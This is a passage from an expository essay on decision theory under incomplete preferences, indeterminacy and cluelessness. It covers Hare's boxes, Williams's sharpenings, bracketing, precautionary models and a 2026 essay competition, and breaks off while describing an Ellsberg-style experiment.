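Hare considered two rules for such choices. To state them, let a(s) be the outcome of action a in state s, and let U be the set of all utility functions that agree with every preference the person has and fill the gaps in those preferences consistently.

- Prospectism permits a if, for at least one u in U, Σ p(s) × u(a(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(b(s)) for every available action b.
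- Deferentialism permits a if there is no available action b and no state s such that the person prefers b(s) to a(s).

Prospectism is E-admissibility with a set of utilities in place of a set of probabilities. It requires the larger box. For any u in U, the larger box's expected utility minus the regular box's is

½ [u(skiing + $1) − u(skiing)] + ½ [u(beach + $1) − u(beach)].

Both brackets are positive because the person prefers each holiday with a dollar to the same holiday without it. If skiing is worth 10, the beach 4 and the dollar 0.1, the larger box is worth 7.1 and the regular box 7. Swapping the values of the holidays changes neither total.

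Deferentialism permits either box. If the coin landed heads, the person is choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and has no preference. They also have no preference if it landed tails.

### Whether to take the dollar

The simplest argument for the larger box is that the dollar is the only known difference between the boxes. Someone who picks the regular box cannot explain the choice by saying that box might hold the ski holiday, since the larger box is just as likely to hold it.

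People already reason this way about money. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) compares a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails with one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second pays more on tails, but it offers an even chance of $3 or $1, while the first offers an even chance of $4 or $2. Stochastic dominance is the principle that we should prefer one gamble to another if, for every level of outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some level a higher chance. It therefore requires preferring the first gamble. Expected utility and Buchak's rule both obey this principle.

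The argument for permitting either box is that people may defer to a better-informed version of themselves. Someone who opened both boxes would have no preference between the contents, whatever they turned out to be, so it seems odd to insist on a preference beforehand. A review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* gives a rescue example. If a person would have no preference between saving one stranger in 3 hours and another in 2.5, they may keep that attitude when they don't know which stranger is where. Miriam Schoenfield adds that decision theory is meant to help people get valuable results, and the chooser knows that the larger box won't yield a more valuable result.

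Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to one's future attitudes does not work in general. Suppose one ticket gives skiing plus a dollar on heads and skiing alone on tails, and another ticket does the reverse. The person knows that they will not be indifferent between the tickets after the toss, but they should still be indifferent now. A defender of deference has to explain why people may adopt a future lack of preference but not a future lack of indifference, and no one has given a good explanation.

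*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* has a better case against prospectism. The person can pay 10 cents for the larger box, or roll a die for free. If they roll a one, they get the regular box, and on any other number they get the larger box. Paying yields a holiday and 90 cents for certain, while rolling yields an average of about 83 cents, so prospectism requires the person to pay. But rolling never gives a result they like less than the one from paying, and five times out of six it gives the same holiday with 10 cents more. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* concludes that rolling must be permissible.

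It does not go further and say that rolling is required, since a rule that always required the option that is never worse and sometimes better would lead to circular preferences. Francis and Gustafsson show this with three gambles of the following kind, where each state has a probability of 1/3:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Skiing + $1 | Beach | Skiing |
| Gamble 2 | Skiing | Skiing + $1 | Beach |
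| Gamble 3 | Beach | Skiing | Skiing + $1 |

Gamble 1 beats gamble 2 in the first state and is not worse in the others. In the same way, gamble 2 beats gamble 3, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. Yet all three offer the same chances of the same prizes.

A prospectist can also answer the die example directly. If the die shows a one, the person who rolled gets the other holiday and misses out on 90 cents. A one-in-six chance of losing 90 cents outweighs a five-in-six chance of gaining 10 cents. The holidays balance out because the coin was fair, so paying is better on monetary grounds. This reasoning seems right, and it also supports taking the dollar in the original case.

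### The same conflict with two people

An authority has a further reason to judge by prospects, because it chooses for many people at once. Tarsney and colleagues compare two policies that each use one coin toss to decide the lives of two people. Under the first, one person gets an artist's life and the other a banker's, and the coin decides who gets which. Under the second, both get a slightly better artist's life if the coin lands heads and a banker's life if it lands tails.

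Each person should prefer the second policy, because it offers the same even chance of a banker's life and an even chance of a better life as an artist. But if the two kinds of life are incomparable, two slightly better-off artists are not a better outcome than an artist and a banker, and neither are two bankers. So the second policy seems better for everyone, although none of its outcomes is better than any outcome of the first.

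Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability itself. They add that anyone who still accepts incomparability should most naturally reject the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if one of its possible results is better than some result of the other. That person would also have to reject deferentialism, which depends on a stronger version of the principle.

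Another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples gives an independent reason to doubt the principle. A job offers $160,000 and 35 days of holiday. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar equally, and each extra day of holiday equally, should prefer the sure package, even if they do not prefer it to either of the others alone. The sure package is better on average in both of the things they care about, which is a good reason to choose it, though Lederman finds such preferences bizarre in people who don't care about coin tosses as such.

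### When no fact settles what an action leads to

In Hare's problem, the coin has landed one way or the other. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks what to do when no such fact exists. He uses an example from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, a machine called the Cabinet. Alpha walks in, the machine disrupts Alpha's body and mind, and someone called Omega walks out. The disruption is just severe enough that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Omega is Alpha.

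Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers a deal. If Alpha pays about $100 now, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about Alpha, and would otherwise spend the money on a last party.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Expected utility at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Reject | 10 | −90 | −40 |

If the Cabinet gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of survival, Alpha should invest, but it gives no such chance. Alpha already knows what will happen to every particle, and that knowledge still doesn't settle which column is the right one.

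Williams considers what Alpha might do if the offer came many times under identical conditions. Always rejecting it would treat indeterminate survival exactly like death, and always investing would treat it exactly like survival. Investing only when the prize is large enough would treat it like partial survival, which he thinks makes sense only if truth comes in degrees or a hidden boundary exists. The remaining option is to invest sometimes and reject the offer at other times. He offers this only as a sketch of why the pattern is worth exploring, and someone who accepts degrees of truth has no reason to accept his argument.

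His model uses "sharpenings", all the ways to draw a precise line that are consistent with the clear cases. An action is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening. When sharpenings disagree, Alpha should choose at random, with a chance of investing equal to the share of sharpenings that favour investing.

### How a choice binds later ones

Making a series of choices at random can turn out badly. Suppose that after Alpha invests, the broker offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels the deal. Cancelling has a utility of 5 if Alpha is Omega and −95 if not. Rejecting the first offer would have given 10 or −90, so investing and then cancelling is worse in both cases. If Alpha made each choice by a separate coin flip, Alpha would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

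Williams proposes that each choice removes the sharpenings that do not support it. Investing is best only if Alpha is Omega, so after investing Alpha must keep acting as if this were true and refuse to cancel. This can be understood in two ways. Alpha may simply keep a record of past choices to stay consistent, or may actually believe that Alpha is Omega, knowing that the belief is arbitrary. Williams is drawn to the second view but does not rest his theory on it.

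Binding is the most useful part of the account for the authority. Suppose the authority gives C to patients with one disease because two extra years of life outweigh a certain loss of memory. It should not then refuse a drug for another disease on the ground that the same loss outweighs the same two years, since no single weight on memory would support both decisions.

The random choice is harder to accept. Adam Elga pointed out that the model seems to tell Alpha to turn down a few dollars offered for waiting five minutes before deciding. With the dollars worth 1 and a 50% chance of investing later, waiting is worth 56 if Alpha is Omega and −94 if not. Deciding at once is worth more on each sharpening, at 100 and −90. Williams avoids this by assuming, for each sharpening, that Alpha will later do what is best on that sharpening, which raises the value of waiting to 101 and −89.

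Tossing a coin is also worth 56 or −94, but no such repair is available for it, and his theory forbids it. So Alpha may choose at random but may not toss a coin to decide, although the odds are the same. He calls this result intriguing and puzzling. A public body would have trouble defending it, since a coin toss lets patients check that the choice was random.

### No hedging

The sharpest difference from ordinary uncertainty concerns compromises. Williams imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death. Doctors can give an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre and cheap one, or none. The following numbers, which include the benefit that the money could have brought to other patients, fit his description:

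| | Patient is alive | Patient is dead | Expected value at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive treatment | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Cheap treatment | 7 | −1 | 3 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the patient is definitely alive or definitely dead and the doctors don't know which, the cheap treatment is a sensible hedge when the probability of life is between 1/8 and 5/8, because it then has the highest expected value. If there is no fact of the matter about whether the patient is alive, the expensive treatment is best on the sharpening that counts the patient as alive, and no treatment is best on the one that counts the patient as dead. The cheap treatment is best on neither, so Williams's theory forbids it.

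E-admissibility would usually permit the cheap treatment, because a set of probabilities normally includes intermediate values such as 0.4. The sharpenings here, however, assign only 1 or 0 to the patient's being alive. The ban on hedging results from the lack of intermediate values, and it does not apply to every kind of indeterminacy.

Suppose, as an example of conflicting values, that a third charity would do 12 units of good for the arts and relieve 12 units of suffering, so it scores 12 at every weight. It beats the homeless charity when the weight on the arts is above 0.52, and it beats the arts charity when that weight is below 0.6. Weights between 0.52 and 0.6 are among the candidates, so choosing this compromise is permissible. An authority torn between longer life and better memory could similarly choose a lower dose of C that preserves some of each, as long as that dose is best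 at some reasonable weight.

Williams's view of conflicting values also applies to Hare's boxes. The box with the added dollar has a higher expected value however the values are weighted, so Williams accepts that people should take it.

### Telling the unknown from the indeterminate

The practical question is whether knowing all the underlying facts would provide the answer. Williams illustrates this with two cases in *Indeterminate Oughts*. In the first, someone thinks they promised at a party to vote for Mary but can't remember, and they could find out from a recording of the party. In the second, they remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and they were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising that a recording wouldn't resolve.

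Two parts of the authority's problem are unknowns that it can investigate. It can run a trial to measure how much memory patients lose on C, and it can ask patients who have taken C to find out how much a typical patient minds the loss. If patients who agree on both points still differ over whether the extra years are worth it, and the authority finds no reason to side with either group, a larger trial will not settle the disagreement.

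| | Unknown outcome | Indeterminate outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence | Worth getting if it could change the choice at a reasonable cost | No use once the underlying facts are known |
| How to choose | Use probabilities, or a rule for partly known ones | Pick an option that is best on some reasonable way of settling the question |
| A compromise | Often sensible | On Williams's theory, allowed only if it is best on one of those ways |
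| Later choices | Change course if new evidence favours it | Keep to the way of settling the question already chosen |

Some of this advice depends on a disputed theory of vagueness. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. On his view, the borderline promise either was a promise or was not, and the doctors' patient is either alive or dead. Looking for more evidence is still pointless, but the uncertainty is ordinary uncertainty about a fact, so hedging is reasonable again. The authority can therefore stop running trials without settling what vagueness is. It should be slower to rule out the cheap treatment, because doing so is justified only if Williamson is wrong and Williams's theory is right.

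## When a known effect comes with one nobody can assess

So far, the authority's table has covered only the effects on its own patients, for whom treatment A is worth a sure 2. Suppose A is an antibiotic. Using it widely might breed a resistant strain that harms people for decades, or it might wipe out the infection and spare them. If the evidence is consistent with any expected value from −50 to 50 for this later effect, A's total runs from −48 to 52, and A is no longer known to help. If B's later effects are just as hard to judge, B is no longer known to harm.

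Philosophers call this situation cluelessness. James Lenman raised it in 2000 as a problem for people who judge actions by their consequences, since they have to count all of them, including those that unfold over centuries. When the authority compares two treatments, it can ignore later effects that would happen whichever it chose. The problem comes from effects that its choice might change in either direction, which can be far larger than anything a trial has measured.

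### The donation case

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, describes a donor choosing between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, looks like the easy choice because the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved the life of a child under five for about $4,500.

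In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) assign values to the outcomes in the example. Saving the child from malaria is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1. Future generations gain 50 if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out.

| Gift | Who is affected | Resources last | Resources run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria | Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 10 |
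| | Future generations | 50 | −100 |
| Make-A-Wish | Critically ill child | 1 | 1 |
| | Future generations | 50 | −100 |

After a gift to Make-A-Wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, so the gift has an expected value of 1 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 6. Saving children's lives could change the size of the population, and with it the strain on resources. After a gift to Against Malaria, the evidence allows any probability q from 0.3 to 0.8, and the expected value is

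10 + (1 − q) × 50 − q × 100 = 60 − 150q.

This falls from 15 at q = 0.3 to −60 at q = 0.8. The malaria gift is better only if q is below 0.36, although its near effect is ten times as large.

The malaria gift is better by 9 in every column of the table. But dominance doesn't settle the choice, because the gift may affect which column turns out to be true.

### Counting every effect

One response is to count the distant effect in full. Neither gift then has the higher expected value at every probability, so maximality permits both. Mogensen reached this conclusion by extending Hilary Greaves's 2016 work. On this view, someone whose only aim is to do the most good may give to either Make-A-Wish or Against Malaria.

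Mogensen's case depends on how little anyone knows about the distant effects of saving a life. More surviving children could mean a larger population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Studies disagree about which effect is stronger. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be better, since it puts more strain on the environment but probably produces more inventions.

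Any of this could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a slight change might matter more than everything else. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, one child's life barely affects the total.

Expected utility needs a probability for each outcome, and here the evidence does not support one. Mogensen therefore considers it naive to reply that ignorance of the future is nothing new and that expected utility already deals with it. He admits that he can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities includes some that favour Make-A-Wish, and relies on the intuition that it does. That seems fair when nobody can tell whether either gift would raise or lower the population.

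Giving to Make-A-Wish would no longer be permissible if a third charity beat it at every probability, even if that charity did not beat Against Malaria. Mogensen suspects that the charities GiveWell recommends would not beat Make-A-Wish in this way, because their distant effects are as obscure as those of bed nets.

Rules that rank every action would not favor the malaria gift either. With these numbers, maximin expected utility selects Make-A-Wish because its lowest expected value is 6, compared with −60 for Against Malaria. Minimax regret also selects Make-A-Wish, because giving there forgoes at most 9, while giving to Against Malaria could forgo 66. Kollin and colleagues consider the exact figures unimportant, but a donor who used either rule would have to defend them.

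### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would give to the malaria charity and not worry about population growth. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this reaction into a rule, which they call bracketing. It requires a list of beneficiaries, which may be people, short periods in people's lives, or regions of space and time. A comparison between two actions is settled for a beneficiary or group if one action is at least as good for them as the other at every probability the evidence allows.

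Bottom-up bracketing starts with individuals:

1. Compare the two actions for each beneficiary separately.
2. Set aside every beneficiary for whom the comparison is not settled.
3. Add up the value for everyone who remains, and prefer the action with the higher total if that comparison is settled.

Top-down bracketing starts with groups:

1. Add up the value for every possible group of beneficiaries, from single people to everyone together.
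2. Keep the groups for which the comparison is settled, and discard any that fits inside a larger one.
3. Prefer an action if it is at least as good for every remaining group and better for at least one.

In the donation case, both versions are meant to set aside future generations and compare the two children, 10 against 1, but neither does so with the published numbers. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 after a gift to Make-A-Wish and at least 0.3 after a gift to Against Malaria. Future generations therefore never do better from the malaria gift and may do worse, so by the paper's definition the comparison for them is settled in favour of Make-A-Wish. Bottom-up bracketing then sets nobody aside and cannot rank the gifts. Top-down bracketing produces two large groups with opposite rankings, because the malaria gift is better for the two children together and Make-A-Wish is better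 for the ill child and future generations together.

The example is easily repaired by supposing that the malaria gift might also lower the probability, say to 0.2. Its expected value then runs from −60 to 30, its effect on future generations could go either way, and both versions select the malaria gift. But the slip shows a limit of bracketing, which sets aside only effects whose direction is unknown. If an effect is known to be harmful or neutral and only its size is uncertain, it stays in the calculation and can leave the whole choice unresolved.

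### An action that is worse in every state

Bottom-up bracketing has a more serious problem. Suppose two actions, X and Y, affect Ann, Bob and Carol, and the probability p of some event could be anything from 0 to 1.

| | If the event happens: Ann, Bob, Carol | Total | If it does not: Ann, Bob, Carol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Y | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

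Ann is better off with X whatever happens. X is better for Bob only if p is above 2/3, and better for Carol only if p is below 1/3, so neither comparison is settled. Under bottom-up bracketing, we set Bob and Carol aside and choose X because it is better for Ann. Yet Y produces a total of 20 and X a total of 11, whether or not the event happens.

The same event affects Bob and Carol in opposite ways. Whether or not it happens, they get a total of 10 from X and 20 from Y, so comparing their totals involves no uncertainty. This is a hedge, like giving half the patients treatment C and half its reverse. Bottom-up bracketing discards Bob and Carol first, so it never adds their payoffs. Top-down bracketing starts with the whole group and chooses Y, because Y is better for the three combined at every probability. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it follows the total for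 everyone whenever that total settles the choice.

The example also tests a principle called Super-Strong Pareto. Under the ordinary Strong Pareto principle, one action is better overall than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Super-Strong Pareto requires only that it be better for someone and that the other action not be better for anyone, even if how the two compare for some people is unresolved. X meets this condition because it is better for Ann. Bottom-up bracketing always satisfies the principle, but top-down bracketing sometimes violates it.

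In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026) defends choosing X. Ann has a complaint if the donor chooses Y, while Bob and Carol, judging by their own prospects, have no complaint about either action. If reasons to help come from individual people, the donor has a reason to choose X and none to choose Y. On this view, top-down bracketing creates a reason by considering Bob and Carol together, though neither provides one individually.

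Mogensen has a good reply. We can use the name Twiggy for whoever would receive 20 under Y. Twiggy is Carol if the event happens and Bob if it doesn't, and gets nothing under X in either case. Twiggy therefore has a complaint against X worth 20. The other of Bob and Carol gains 10 from X, and Ann gains 1. When people are labelled this way, every comparison is settled and bottom-up bracketing chooses Y. Impartial Partially could object that Bob and Carol are real people and Twiggy is only a description, but many of the people affected by a choice today are not yet born, and we can only pick them out by description.

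Top-down bracketing can, oddly, recommend one action in every district and a different one for the country as a whole. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, gets exactly what Ann gets, and that Ann and Bob live in one district and Carol and Dan in another. A district officer who considers only Ann and Bob cannot tell which action gives them the higher total, so decides by Ann alone and chooses X. The officer for Carol and Dan decides by Dan alone and also chooses X. A national authority that considers all four chooses Y, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because Bob and Carol provide a strong reason for Y only when someone considers them together. That seems right, since each officer ignores half of the hedge, but an organisation using the rule has to decide at which level to apply it.

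### Rankings that go in a circle

Both versions can also rank three actions in a circle. In this example, p can again be anything from 0 to 1.

| | Ann | Bob, if the event happens | Bob, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Whether X or Y is better for Bob is unresolved, and so is whether Y or Z is better for him. The effects on Ann therefore settle both comparisons, ranking X above Y and Y above Z. But Z is better for Bob than X by 8 or 10, which outweighs Ann's loss of 2, so Z ranks above X. The ranking is circular because the effects on Bob count only in the comparison between X and Z.

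Many philosophers think "better than" cannot go in a circle. Kollin and colleagues answer that their ranking concerns what to choose from a pair, not which outcome is better. For three or more actions, they suggest excluding an action only if some rival ranks above that action and above everything ranked below it. All three actions in the circle then remain permissible, but a slightly worse copy of X does not. They have a separate version of the rule for the question of whether someone with a circular ranking would lose out over a series of choices.

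### Is an open comparison a reason for neither side?

The philosopher Brian Hedden objected to Super-Strong Pareto in 2024. When two actions are exactly equal for Bob, his reasons balance, so even a tiny advantage for Ann decides the choice. But if the comparison for Bob is open, Hedden argues that Ann's advantage need not decide it, because Bob's reasons do not balance and "there was no tie to be broken." The test of adding a week of life to one of two incomparable treatments supports him, because it shows that an open comparison does not behave like a tie.

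Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question. They say Hedden assumes that Bob's unsettled interests still have weight, whereas on their view, if it is unsettled which action is better for someone, that person's interests give no reason to choose either. They offer no independent proof of this, and argue only that bracketing, especially the top-down version, handles cluelessness satisfactorily and in line with common sense. Impartial Partially adds that reasons to help someone depend on how much better off the person would be with one action than with another.

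The reply works as a defence, since Hedden hasn't shown that his is the only way to weigh reasons. But bracketing ignores the size of what it sets aside. Suppose a new treatment is certain to be worth 0.01 to patients, and its effect on later generations lies between −1,000 and 1. The later effect could be good or bad, so both versions set it aside and favour the treatment over doing nothing. The largest possible harm to later generations is a thousand times the largest possible gain to them, and an authority should hesitate before ignoring it. Bracketing is more attractive when, as far as anyone can tell, the later effect is about as likely to be good as bad, or when nobody can say even roughly how good or bad it could be.

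Kollin and colleagues use bracketing against longtermism, roughly the view that what matters most is how actions affect the far future. If donors are generally more clueless about distant effects, they should concentrate on near ones. Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism, doubt that any plausible range is wide enough to make efforts to prevent a catastrophe look worthless. But cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, and research on dangerous germs could help someone build a weapon. These examples show that harm is possible, but a donor still has to judge whether the evidence on each project shows if it would do more good than harm.

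### Guarding against surprises

A more cautious response is to avoid actions that might have an effect nobody can assess. Under the precautionary principle, people should take precautions against a serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen. The European Commission adopted a statement on the principle in 2000.

The standard criticism is that a strong version of this principle, which excludes any option that might lead to catastrophe, can exclude every option. The authority might breed a resistant strain if it gives patients the antibiotic, but the infection might spread and mutate if it gives them nothing. A smaller dose could also do serious harm, so the principle would rule out all three.

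Simon Grant and John Quiggin gave the principle a more useful form in 2013. They compare an action with well-understood consequences to one that depends heavily on possibilities nobody has thought of. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the less familiar action look better than it is. Their version therefore favours the action less exposed to bad surprises, without forbidding anything outright.

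In November 2026, Dominitz and Manski turned this comparison into a formula. They add a residual state, r, to the listed states to represent everything that nobody has listed. Economists had previously tried giving such a state a probability and a distribution of outcomes. Dominitz and Manski instead give it a degree of membership, μ(r), between 0 and 1, as they do for the listed states. They assume only that the difference between the actions' outcomes in r lies within known bounds.

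Let C be the action that does better in the listed states and A the safe one. In the residual state, A is better than C by at least L and at most U. Their first rule multiplies each action's welfare in every state by that state's degree of membership and adds up the results. Let G be C's lead over A in this sum for the listed states. Then

- A wins if μ(r) × L is at least G,
- C wins if μ(r) × U is at most G, and
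- the rule cannot rank them if G lies between these two amounts.

The authority's favourable and unfavourable states both have a membership of 1. C is better than A by 8 in one and worse by 6 in the other, so G is 2. Suppose an unlisted side effect would make C between 5 and 40 worse than A. A is then preferred if μ(r) is at least 0.4, and C is preferred if μ(r) is at most 0.05. Between those values, the authority needs some other way to choose.

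Minimax regret always gives an answer. C's largest regret is 6 in the listed states and 40 × μ(r) in the residual one, while A's is 8. The rule therefore selects A, the safe treatment, once μ(r) reaches 0.2. More generally, it selects A if μ(r) × U is at least as large as A's largest weighted regret across all states, including the residual one.

That last condition matters because unlisted effects can also be good. If C might also turn out to be up to 45 better than A in some way nobody has listed, A's regret in the residual state is 45 × μ(r), which is always more than C's 40 × μ(r). The safe treatment then never wins, however seriously the authority takes unlisted effects. The case for precaution depends on the possible unlisted harm being larger than the possible unlisted benefit, so it doesn't apply to an effect that might go equally far in either direction.

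Dominitz and Manski apply the model to climate policy. They say that the study by Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio was too optimistic if warming could exceed the forecasts of all six of its climate models, and that rapid cuts in emissions may then be the safe option. Someone could answer that rapid cuts might have unlisted harms too. In the model, the two sides disagree about the values of μ(r), L and U. The model cannot supply these values, and Dominitz and Manski admit that people may struggle to choose one for μ(r).

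### When the unlisted effects dominate

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the authors of the bracketing paper, thinks that unlisted effects prevent any comparison at all for people who care equally about everyone who will ever live. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign it a higher expected value.
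2. If the person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such reason, and relying on a best guess would be arbitrary.
3. Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse, partly because many of them have not occurred to anyone.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on these grounds. People would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion. A health authority also has a duty to its own patients, so it could accept the whole argument and still choose A over B.

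DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether unknown effects are good or bad doesn't make the two possibilities exactly equal, so we can't assume, as some object, that these effects cancel out. Discovering a new consequence should change someone's view of what else they may have missed, and the possibilities would then no longer be exactly balanced. With the antibiotic, for example, a doctor might have assumed that all unlisted effects cancelled out before anyone had thought of resistance. Learning about resistance is a reason to suspect similar problems with other drugs of that kind.

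Another objection is that the argument would also rule out everyday decisions, since people overlook possibilities there too. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison is unjustified when it depends on arbitrary choices about the details. In everyday matters, people understand the mechanisms better and have a record of success. The reply fits Dominitz and Manski's model quite well. The authority may be able to say how badly an unlisted side effect could hurt its patients, but nobody can give a useful bound on the harm to everyone who will ever live.

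It is still unclear where everyday understanding ends and cluelessness begins. Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) presses this point and argues that the most radical version of DiGiovanni's conclusion fails in at least some contrived cases. The vague boundary doesn't refute DiGiovanni's argument, just as the vague boundary of baldness doesn't show that nobody is bald. But it does mean that anyone who claims we are clueless about a particular choice has to argue for that separately.

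### The 2026 replies

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, opened an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, invited entrants to attack either a premise or the step from the premises to the conclusion, or to explain what an altruist should do if the argument is right. They offered ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 for an entry that changed the debate. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper.

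The competition drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Elliott Thornley won first prize for attacking the step to DiGiovanni's conclusion. His argument resembles the case for E-admissibility over maximality. Treatment D, for example, is never the best option, and a mixture of A and C beats it at every probability, although neither A nor C does so alone. The authority is therefore justified in preferring that mixture to D, even if it cannot rank A, C and D against one another. Under standard assumptions, for every action that is never best, there is some mixture that beats it. If any such action exists, DiGiovanni's conclusion is false.

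Thornley also advises people to avoid actions that are never best and to choose one that is the single best action at some probability. He looks for actions to avoid by comparing each one with its neighbours. Someone giving $5 to Make-A-Wish could have given $4.99 or $5.01, and it is hard to see how reflection could lead them to favour exactly $5. But if a cent makes no difference, the three gifts may tie, and a tie doesn't rule out any of them. Thornley accepted this when a reader pointed it out, and instead asked directly whether reflection could make the $5 gift one of the best available, which is a much harder question to answer.

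Clifton called the argument "really neat" but did not change his mind about cluelessness. An action that is best at one probability may be terrible at another, so he thinks being best at some probability is too weak a reason to override other moral views. He also doubts that people can tell which actions are never best, or that they must prefer a mixture when they prefer neither of its parts. The donation case supports his first objection. Each gift is the better one at some probability, so Thornley's rule permits both, just as maximality does. Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it doesn't help people choose between the gifts, which is the choice that made cluelessness seem troubling.

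Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. When p could be anything from 0.42 to 0.99, maximality cannot rank C above A, because A is slightly better at the bottom of the range. A tiny change to that end would turn no preference into a definite one. One of Vinding's formulas is

degree = (midpoint of one action's range − midpoint of the other's) / (sum of half the width of each range).

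C's range runs from 1.88 to 9.86, with a midpoint of 5.87 and a half-width of 3.99. A is always worth 2, so the formula favours C by 3.87/3.99, or 0.97. In the repaired donation case, the malaria gift has a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45, so the formula favours Make-A-Wish by 21/45, or 0.47. Unlike bracketing, the formula reflects the fact that the malaria gift's possible harm is larger than its possible benefit.

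Mogensen found the essay's criticisms of maximality important but was unsure what a degree of preference means, since whether to prefer one action to another looks like a yes-or-no question. Clifton objected that the formula can reverse its answer when both actions gain the same extra consequences. This cannot happen when only one probability is unknown, as with treatment C. In such cases the formula always favours the same action as minimax regret. The reversal can happen in more complicated problems, including any realistic assessment of the far future. Clifton's main worry is that the ends of the range are so vague there that nobody could say which midpoint is higher. This is a serious difficulty because the formula relies on those ends.

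*Impartial Partially* shared second prize for its defence of bottom-up bracketing. DiGiovanni said it moved him towards that version, though he would prefer to apply it to moments in people's lives instead of whole lives. He remains pessimistic about how much it can help. Saving a child from malaria will probably be good for some future people and bad for others, and nobody knows how the two groups compare. Bracketing cannot set these people aside, because the comparison is settled for each of them individually, and their total remains unclear. The donation case avoids this problem only because it treats all future generations as a single beneficiary.

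The judges did not award the $50,000 prize, which remains open. They saw promise in the winning essays but did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was judging replies to his own argument, alongside a co-author and the philosopher whose example they had both used, so the judges' verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Their specific objections to each essay are more useful, because readers can check them.

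## Deciding how cautious to be

Several of the rules have a setting that the user must choose, and the axioms behind them allow a wide range. To choose between A and C, the authority may have to set a weight α on the upper expected value, a confidence ρ in its best guess, or a risk function. One possible guide is the choices people already make, which economists and psychologists have studied since the 1960s.

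### What Ellsberg's urn measures

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people who bet on it choose the bets with known chances of winning. These choices are consistent with a worst-case rule but not with expected utility.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called this behaviour deliberate and orderly. He had tried his bets on leading theorists and given them time to reconsider. Some obeyed Savage's axioms, some broke them and felt guilty, and others broke them and stood by their choices. Savage himself was in the last group when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg thought these people acted as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied, but did not expect the worst.

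He explained these choices with the best-guess rule. If someone has confidence ρ in a best guess of 1/3 for black, and winning has a utility of 1, a bet on black is worth ρ/3 and a bet on red is worth 1/3. Any ρ below 1 therefore produces the usual choices, so we can tell from the bets that someone dislikes ambiguity, but not how much.

An experimenter can measure ρ by finding the known chance of winning that the person considers exactly as good as the bet on black. If that chance is 25%, ρ is 0.75, and if it is 26%, ρ is 0.78. With a best guess of 0.5 for p, the authority chooses C only if ρ is above 0.76, so a difference of one percentage point in a bet about coloured balls would decide which treatment patients get. There is also little reason to think that someone is as confident in a guess about a disease as in a guess about an urn.

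### Measuring 154 people's choices

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer experiment to give a better picture of how people differ. It analyses choices by 154 people, which David Ahn and colleagues had collected for a 2014 paper. In each of 50 rounds, subjects divided a budget among three assets, whose prices changed from round to round. There were three possible states, and each asset paid out in a different one. Subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3 and that the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way, like black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Anyone who disliked ambiguity could buy equal amounts of the two assets with unknown chances, so that the payout was the same in both of those states.

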